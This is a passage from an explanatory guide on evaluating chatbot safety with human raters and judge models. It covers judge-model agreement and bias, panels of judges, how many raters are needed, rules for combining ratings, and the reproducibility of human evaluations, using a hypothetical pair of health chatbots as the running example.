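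In all three studies, the original judge scored below the human baseline overall, although the shortfall was small for the messages in the table and not significant for a third task on code readability. The newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently do better. Even in easy cases, where all three people gave the same score for how completely a summary described some code, the newer models' agreement with that score was only 0.52 to 0.68. Judges may do better or worse on medical advice, but a team can't assume that a newer model reaches the human baseline.

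### Whose judgments the models resemble

*Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared GPT-4 with the public raters in DICES. GPT-4's verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the raters' average ratings of the 350 conversations, compared with 0.51 for the typical individual rater. The comparison was fair because both were measured against the same target. The average of three randomly chosen raters reached 0.72, so one run of GPT-4 was a good substitute for one rater but not for three.

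GPT-4 was more lenient than most people about advice and stricter about prejudice. It passed 27 conversations that most people called unsafe. In 17 of these, the user had asked for medical, legal, financial or personal advice and received an innocuous reply. The raters seem to have objected to a chatbot advising on such matters at all. GPT-4 also failed 21 conversations that most people passed, and 15 of those involved a biased remark or a reply that didn't challenge a hateful one. Newer models may judge differently, but a judge that is lenient about advice would make both health chatbots look safer than patients think they are.

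Movva and colleagues couldn't tell whether GPT-4 agreed more with some ethnic groups than others, because each group had too few raters. Newer work has found differences. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested 23 judge models on politeness, intimacy and offensiveness and found that their ratings tended to be closest to those of White, college-educated people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), about what counts as reasonable in law, found small differences between groups that ran in much the same direction for every model family, so using several models may not correct these differences.

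Models also disagree with one another less than people do. *StereoTales* (2026) found this when 247 people in the UK and a set of language models rated how harmful 1,580 stereotypes were. The two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.64. The models rated stereotypes about gender as more harmful than the people did, and gender is a topic on which developers have long worked to reduce bias.

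*LLM-as-a-Demographic* found that telling a language model judge to answer as a particular kind of person, such as an older woman or a Black man, had little effect on average. GPT-4 also couldn't predict which conversations Black, Asian or Latino raters would find less safe than White raters did. The health team therefore has to ask older patients directly to learn what they think.

### When a judge model is still an improvement

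The alternative to a judge model is sometimes a much cruder program. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) studied Garak, a widely used scanner that sends a model many attacks and reports how often they succeed. Most of Garak's built-in evaluators look for fixed words or patterns. The researchers rescored the same responses with a judge model, Grok 4.1. The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of responses in six. Like the earlier comparison of eight evaluators, this shows how much a success rate can depend on the scorer.

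In the 22 unstable categories, Grok's verdicts matched those of a third evaluator, GPT-5.2, 89% of the time, compared with 72% for the built-in evaluators. If Grok and GPT-5.2 made the same mistake, this comparison would count it as correct. GPT-5.2 agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 responses, though one of the researchers supplied all the labels. Grok was also worse than the built-in evaluators in four categories, so replacing every fixed rule would have made some results less accurate.

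Erez and colleagues estimate that a reported success rate could be off by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. This is close to a worst case because they base it on the share of responses on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed, as if every disagreement shifted the rate in the same direction, when misses and false alarms partly cancel.

### Panels of judge models

A panel of judge models can correct the errors of a single judge, but only if the models make different mistakes. Three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time reach the right majority verdict 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, their majority is right only 80% of the time, and the team pays for two extra judges without gaining any accuracy.

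Real panels are closer to the second case than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. With k judges and an average correlation r between their errors, the panel is worth this many independent votes:

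effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. If new judges were equally correlated, adding more could never raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Human raters also share errors, but the same calculation gave them between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three datasets that Kohli tested.

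On the first dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On the other two, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Erez and colleagues found similarly that a majority of three judges scored 88.1% and the best one 89.3%. But a team often doesn't know in advance which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the first dataset, so the panel was clearly better than a judge picked at random. A well-known 2024 study by Verga and colleagues could favour panels because, as Kohli points out, it compared them with the average judge.

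A panel can average out one model's severity, odd mistakes and preference for its own answers, but not the errors its members share, which can come from similar training data, a common blind spot about a drug, or an unclear prompt the team gave them all. Some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that most people read another way.

### Validating a judge for the health chatbots

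The team should first settle on one prompt and record the exact version of the judge model. Then it needs human ratings to compare with the judge's. Four pharmacists could independently rate the same 400 answers, 200 from each chatbot, which would take each of them 20 hours instead of 96. Half of the answers should be a random sample, and the rest should be ones likely to divide people, such as those on which two judge models disagree.

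To apply the method of He and colleagues, the team leaves out each pharmacist in turn. It compares both that pharmacist and the judge with the majority of the other three, and calls an answer disputed if those three disagree. The left-out pharmacist then has no influence on which answers count as disputed. The results might look like this, with about 100 answers in each row:

| Answers | Judge matches the majority | Left-out pharmacist matches the majority |
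|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A, agreed | 96% | 97% |
| Chatbot A, disputed | 70% | 72% |
| Chatbot B, agreed | 88% | 97% |
| Chatbot B, disputed | 58% | 71% |

This judge is nearly as good as a pharmacist on A's answers but much worse on B's, so it isn't fit to compare the two chatbots. An overall figure of 78% would have hidden the problem. The team should also count misses and false alarms separately for each chatbot, since the correction formula given earlier needs both.

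If the team wants to measure patients' opinions, it should repeat the comparison with patients and report each age group separately, with enough raters in each.

Even a judge that passes these checks should not decide everything. He and colleagues recommend keeping human review for contested items. The team can send a pharmacist any answer that scores near the cut-off or gets a different verdict on a second run, along with a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because confident judges can be wrong. When all nine models Kohli tested agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

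The team should keep the 400 rated answers private and score them again whenever the judge's version or prompt changes. The answers are the same, so any shift in the scores must come from the judge. If the scores shift, the team has to rescore its earlier results before comparing them with new ones. The team also needs new human ratings for each new version of a chatbot, because a judge that was accurate on the old answers may not be accurate on the new ones.

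## Deciding how many raters are needed and combining their ratings

Even with a good judge model, the health team needs people to check the judge and to find out what patients think. Suppose the team can pay for 900 ratings of chatbot A's answers. It could ask three people to rate the same 300 answers, or 30 people to rate the same 30 answers. The second plan gives a much more precise estimate of how safe patients find the chatbot.

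### Why more answers can't make up for too few raters

In terms of the four-part sum from the first section, if K raters each score all N answers, their average score contains the overall mean and the averages of N item effects, K rater effects and NK remainders. When values are independent, the variance of their average is the variance of a single value divided by the number of values. This gives:

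variance of the mean = item variance / N + rater variance / K + remainder variance / NK

The standard error is the square root of this. Adding answers shrinks the first and last terms, but N doesn't appear in the middle one. Suppose that on a five-point scale the item variance is 0.5, the rater variance 0.2 and the remainder variance 0.6:

| Answers | Raters | Ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
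| 300 | 3 | 900 | 0.26 |
| 90 | 10 | 900 | 0.16 |
| 45 | 20 | 900 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 30 | 900 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 100 | 900 | 0.24 |
| 30,000 | 3 | 90,000 | 0.26 |

The three raters in the last row do 100 times as much work as those in the first but barely reduce the uncertainty, because nearly all of it comes from how severe those three raters are. A hundred raters scoring nine answers also give an uncertain result, because it depends on which nine answers the team happened to pick.

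The raters don't all have to score the same answers. With 300 answers and 30 raters, the team could give each rater 30 answers, so that each answer gets three ratings. That is still 900 ratings, but the standard error falls to about 0.09. The precision of an estimate based on three ratings per answer therefore depends on how many people gave the ratings. However, three ratings are too few to measure how much people disagree about any one answer.

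The formula assumes that the raters are a random sample of the people whose opinion the team wants, so it doesn't account for the bias that weighting is meant to correct.

### When the same people rate both chatbots

If the team only wants to know which chatbot is better, it can subtract each rater's score for B from the same rater's score for A on the same question. As with the strict pharmacists, severity then cancels, but a rater's preference for one chatbot stays in the difference:

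variance of the difference = question variance / N + preference variance / K + remainder variance / NK

Here the question variance measures how much A's lead over B changes from question to question, and the preference variance measures how much it changes from rater to rater. Suppose these are 0.3 and 0.05, and the remainder variance is 1.2 (twice the earlier figure, because each difference contains two ratings). With three raters and 300 questions, the standard error is 0.14, and adding more questions could not bring it below 0.13. If the raters differed only in severity, the preference variance would be zero and the standard error would be 0.05. If three people scored A and three others scored B, differences in severity alone would make the standard error at least 0.37.

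The team can use the formula to plan how many raters and questions it needs. For a standard error of 0.1, six raters would each need to score both answers to 300 questions, while ten would need only 84. With five raters or fewer, no number of questions is enough. The team can estimate the variances from a pilot in which, say, ten people score both chatbots' answers to 20 questions. Three people would be too few to estimate how much raters differ. For the same reason, the usual margin of two standard errors is too narrow for three raters. If most of the uncertainty comes from differences between raters, the margin should be about 4.3 standard errors for three raters and 2.3 for ten.

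Repeated evaluations show both patterns. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, collected results from research groups that reran published human evaluations with new raters. In one, five people had rated the readability of questions and answers about children's stories from 1 to 5, and five others later did the same:

| Source of the questions and answers | First group | Second group |
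|---|---|---|
| Reference set | 4.95 | 4.38 |
| New system | 4.71 | 3.85 |
| Baseline system | 4.08 | 3.14 |

The second group was stricter throughout, but the order stayed the same and the new system's lead over the baseline hardly changed (0.63 and 0.71). In another case, two groups of six people scored how well six systems kept a sentence's meaning while changing its style. The first group ranked a paraphrasing system first, with 90 out of 100, while the second ranked it last, with 46. A difference in strictness can't explain that change in rank. The groups may have had different ideas of what counts as the same meaning, although with 50 sentences per system, chance may also have played some part.

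### How to divide a fixed budget

The variances above are invented. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied the same trade-off with simulated ratings that followed the patterns in real datasets, including DICES and D3CODE. One simulated model gave each possible answer as often as the raters did, and a second was the same except for 30% random noise. The researchers then looked for the smallest number of ratings needed for a significance test to show that the first model was better.

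The best number of ratings per item depended on the metric. Some metrics compare the full spread of answers, so a model does well if it calls a comment toxic about as often as people do. With one of these metrics, 500 to 1,000 ratings were enough on the three datasets about safety and offensiveness, at 80 to 140 ratings per item. Accuracy reduces each item to its most common label and counts the matches. It required 1,000 to 2,500 ratings and worked best with one or two per item. With many answers per item, the worse model's sensible answers outnumber its random ones, so its most common labels make it look as good as the better model.

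Pandita and colleagues conclude that collecting more than ten ratings per item is often a better use of a fixed budget than the customary three to five. But their best designs cover very few items. Five hundred ratings at 80 per item cover six conversations, and the other two designs cover seven or eight comments. This works in the simulation because the worse model is noisy on every item. A real chatbot may answer nearly everything well but fail on drug interactions. If 5% of questions reveal the problem, seven random questions will miss it 70% of the time, however many people rate the answers. The health team should therefore decide how many questions it needs to cover the dangers before deciding how many raters to assign to each.

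The simulation also treated every rating as independent, as if new people rated each item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used bootstrap sampling in a follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, drawing repeatedly from real ratings to see how much the result varies. In one version, they drew raters separately for each item, while in the others they kept track of who had rated what. Every DICES rater had seen every conversation, so they drew a set of people and used the same people for every conversation. In Toxicity, a dataset of social media comments, the same people had rated whole batches of 20 comments, so they drew raters for a batch at a time.

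The Toxicity evaluation needed many more ratings when the analysis kept track of which rater gave each one. For four of the eight metrics, including accuracy, the number required rose from 500 to 2,500. For three others it doubled from 500 to 1,000, and for the last it rose from 1,000 to 2,500. The researchers tested no totals between 250 and 500 or between 1,000 and 2,500, so the fivefold increase could be anything from just over twofold to nearly tenfold. More ratings are needed because one strict rater shifts a whole batch. If five people rate 20 comments each, the 100 ratings reflect only five people's levels of strictness.

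On DICES, when the worse model had 30% of its answers randomised, seven of the eight metrics required the same number of ratings whether or not Pandita and colleagues kept track of who had given them. With 20% randomised, accuracy required 25,000 ratings when they ignored who had given them, and even 50,000 were not enough when they kept track. A team that treats its ratings as independent can easily believe it has proved a difference when it has too few raters to do so.

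For D3CODE, the researchers only drew raters separately, so those results can't show the effect of shared raters. The simulation had favoured one or two ratings per item for accuracy, but accuracy worked best with 100 per comment on D3CODE and 40 on DICES, which complicates the advice about that metric. These large numbers are also less reliable than they look, because the average D3CODE comment had fewer than 40 raters, so a draw of 100 counts many people more than once. When the researchers cut DICES to five raters, its results began to resemble those for Toxicity. The recommended number of ratings per item may therefore depend partly on how many raters the original dataset had.

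No single number of raters suits every evaluation, but the health team can run the same kind of check on its own pilot. It would draw raters and questions at random from the pilot, allowing repeats, then recalculate A's lead, and do this 1,000 times. If the lead often changes sign, the team needs more raters, more questions or both.

### Five ways to combine the same ratings

When raters disagree, the rule the team uses to combine their ratings can determine which chatbot wins. Suppose six younger and four older patients score ten answers from each chatbot from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (safe), and a score of 1 or 2 means "unsafe".

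They agree about all of B's answers, giving seven of them a 5 and three a 2. They also agree on six of A's answers, giving four a 5 and two a 2. A's other four answers explain how to stop taking a medicine without seeing a doctor first. The younger patients give each of these a 4 and the older patients give each a 1. These are the shares of unsafe answers under different rules:

| Rule | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Safer chatbot |
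|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each answer | 20% | 30% | A |
| Mean score below 3 | 60% | 30% | B |
| Full distribution: share of all ratings | 36% | 30% | B |
| By group: younger patients | 20% | 30% | A |
| By group: older patients | 60% | 30% | B |
| Arbitration (three of the four disputed answers unsafe) | 50% | 30% | B |

Under majority vote, the older patients lose all four disputes even though they agree with each other completely. If the pool had six older and four younger patients, the older patients would win all four and A's rate would be 60%. Majority vote works well when a question has a right answer and raters make occasional, independent mistakes, but here the result depends mostly on how many patients from each age group are in the pool.

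The mean gives more influence to people who choose extreme scores. The disputed answers average 2.8, just below the middle of the scale. If the older patients had given them a 2 instead of a 1, the average would be 3.2 and A's rate would drop to 20%, even though the older patients would still consider the answers unsafe. A mean can also describe a view that nobody holds, such as a 3 for the replies that the psychiatrists scored 2 and 4.

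Keeping the full distribution avoids both problems. The 36% is the chance that a randomly chosen rater objects to a randomly chosen answer, and the team can weight the ratings if the pool doesn't match the patients. The distribution also separates the four answers that split the raters from the two that everyone rejected. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* illustrates how two comments can have the same most common label even if raters lean towards "toxic" much more clearly on one of them. The team still has to decide how many objections are too many.

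Results by group show who objects, which the overall figure of 36% does not. But K in the variance formula is then the number of raters in that group, and four older patients are far too few for a precise estimate.

Suppose the arbitrator is a pharmacist and finds that three of the four disputed answers involve medicines that are dangerous to stop suddenly. An arbitrator can supply facts like this that most of the raters didn't know. But if the raters disagree about whether patients should make such decisions alone, arbitration replaces ten opinions with one. If the team keeps the original ratings alongside the arbitrator's, as Weidinger and colleagues did, readers can at least see that there was a dispute.

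The health team could sensibly have a pharmacist decide the factual questions first, then report patients' views by group and limit the share of answers that any group may call unsafe. If the limit is 40%, chatbot A fails because older patients exceed it, and chatbot B passes. The team should choose these rules before it sees the ratings, because in this example one could reasonably argue for either chatbot.

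A real evaluation of three systems that write definitions of scientific terms shows how much the rule can matter. Two raters looked for factual errors, and the researchers reported the share of definitions in which both raters saw an error and the share in which at least one did. According to Belz and colleagues, a later group repeated this with two new raters:

| System | Both, original | At least one, original | Both, repeat | At least one, repeat |
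|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 16% | 38% | 57% | 78% |
| GeDi | 33% | 52% | 51% | 78% |
| DExperts | 67% | 86% | 54% | 78% |

In the original study, the stricter rule for counting an error lowered every system's error rate but left their order unchanged. In the repeat, SVM came last under one rule and all three systems tied under the other. Changing the two raters affected the results more than changing the rule did, moving SVM from clearly the best system to slightly the worst.

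### When the ratings train a model

Companies also use ratings to train models, so the rule for combining them can affect how a chatbot behaves as well as how it scores. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to judge answers that a model without safety filters gave to prompts related to gender. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which gave 27,375 ratings. Each answer had about three raters on average, and they gave different scores in 85% of cases.

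The researchers then trained seven fairly small models on different versions of these ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' new answers. This is how much the toxicity score changed, on average, compared with no such training:

| What the researchers varied | Version | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Five points | −0.242 |
| | Three points | −0.225 |
| | Two points | −0.198 |
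| Handling of disagreement | Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| | Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| | Majority vote | −0.158 |
| | Use one rater's score | −0.146 |
| | Keep only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

The choice of rater group had smaller effects. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

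Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that preserving it makes models safer. Part of the advantage may come from having more data. Raters were unanimous on only about 15% of the 1,761 answers, so training only on those leaves roughly 260, and majority vote turns three ratings into one. But averaging also leaves one score per answer, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. Unlike a majority vote, an average reflects how strongly people felt, and much of the benefit may come from that.

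The study measures the effects of training, so it can't show which rule would give the health team the most accurate evaluation of a chatbot's safety. The results also depend on how GPT-4o-mini rates toxicity and emotional awareness. Its ratings matched those of human experts 85% of the time, but judge models tend to rate like White, college-educated people, which could help explain why it gave better ratings to the models trained on White participants' ratings.

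### Whether anyone can repeat the evaluation

The repeated evaluations of story questions, rewritten sentences and scientific definitions all come from ReproHum, a project studying what makes human evaluations of language systems repeatable. Its first difficulty was finding studies that anyone could rerun. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) began with 177 papers published between 2018 and 2022. They excluded papers that reported no suitable evaluation, and those whose evaluations would cost more than about $2,000 to repeat or needed specialists such as doctors, which left 116.

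Fewer than 5% of the 116 papers came with enough public information to repeat the evaluation. Belz and colleagues wrote to every paper's authors and received replies about 39% of the papers. Many who replied could not help, most often because they had changed jobs and nobody had kept the files. After several rounds of questions, the project had the details it needed for 15 papers, or 13%.

To check the 5% estimate, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, searched the public material for 20 randomly chosen papers, which reported 26 experiments. They again found both the rating form and the rated outputs for only 5% of the papers. Other basic details were often missing too:

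| Detail | Experiments where it was clear (of 26) |
|---|---|
| Number of outputs rated | 22 |
| Raters per output | 19 |
| Total number of raters | 14 |
| Type of rater, such as students or crowdworkers | 14 |
| Outputs per rater | 13 |
| Definitions shown to raters | 5 |
| Instructions | 3 |
| Practice before the main task | 2 |
| Training | 1 |

Some of these details may be missing because there was nothing to report. For example, researchers who didn't train their raters may not think to say so. But a reader can't tell whether the raters had no training or the paper forgot to describe it.

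A good description isn't always enough to repeat an experiment. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) repeated a precisely described experiment on detecting translation errors, but only with the original team's support. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, could not reproduce a result about the fluency of AI-written text. They had neither the original participants nor their individual responses, which makes it harder to find out where the original and new participants differed.

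Belz and colleagues also found flaws in five of the six experiments they prepared for repetition. Researchers had published wrong figures, failed to shuffle the outputs as intended, or applied attention checks to only some of the participants. In one case, the researchers had used a preferred participant's judgments instead of averaging everyone's.

By 2025, the project had results for 26 repeated ratings of qualities such as fluency or informativeness. By the project's own cut-offs, the new scores were close to the original in eight cases, moderately close in 13 and far off in five. The original authors had helped with these studies, so the average published evaluation may well be harder to reproduce.

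Studies with more raters tended to give more similar results when repeated, as the variance formula would predict, but other factors also mattered. One study, which asked more than 130 raters to count how many facts in a text the data contradicted, was among the least reproducible. Another study had only three raters and reproduced well on all three qualities they judged.

### What to report

ReproHum's experience suggests a short list of things to publish with any human evaluation:

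- the exact outputs that people rated, and the prompts and system versions that produced them
- the rating form as raters saw it, with all instructions, definitions and examples
- who the raters were, how the team recruited, trained and paid them, and how it checked any expertise
- the total number of raters, and how many outputs each person rated
- how the team shuffled the outputs and what it hid from raters
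- which checks the team ran, whom it excluded and what it did with their ratings
- every individual rating, with an anonymous code that stays the same for each rater
- the rule for combining ratings, when the team chose it, and the result under at least one other reasonable rule
- a margin of error that allows for the choice of raters as well as the choice of outputs

The anonymous codes take almost no effort, and they also let a reader check whether one strict person changed the result or run the kind of bootstrap that Pandita and colleagues used. Otherwise, the reader has to treat the ratings as independent. The team should be careful about adding personal details, because age, ethnicity and occupation together may identify someone in a small pool, and broad age bands are usually safer than exact ages.

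Authors are poor judges of whether they have left something out. Belz and colleagues suggest asking an outsider to fill in a standard datasheet about the experiment and seeing where they get stuck. The health team could also give its published files to a colleague who wasn't involved in the evaluation and ask them to recalculate the share of unsafe answers for each chatbot.
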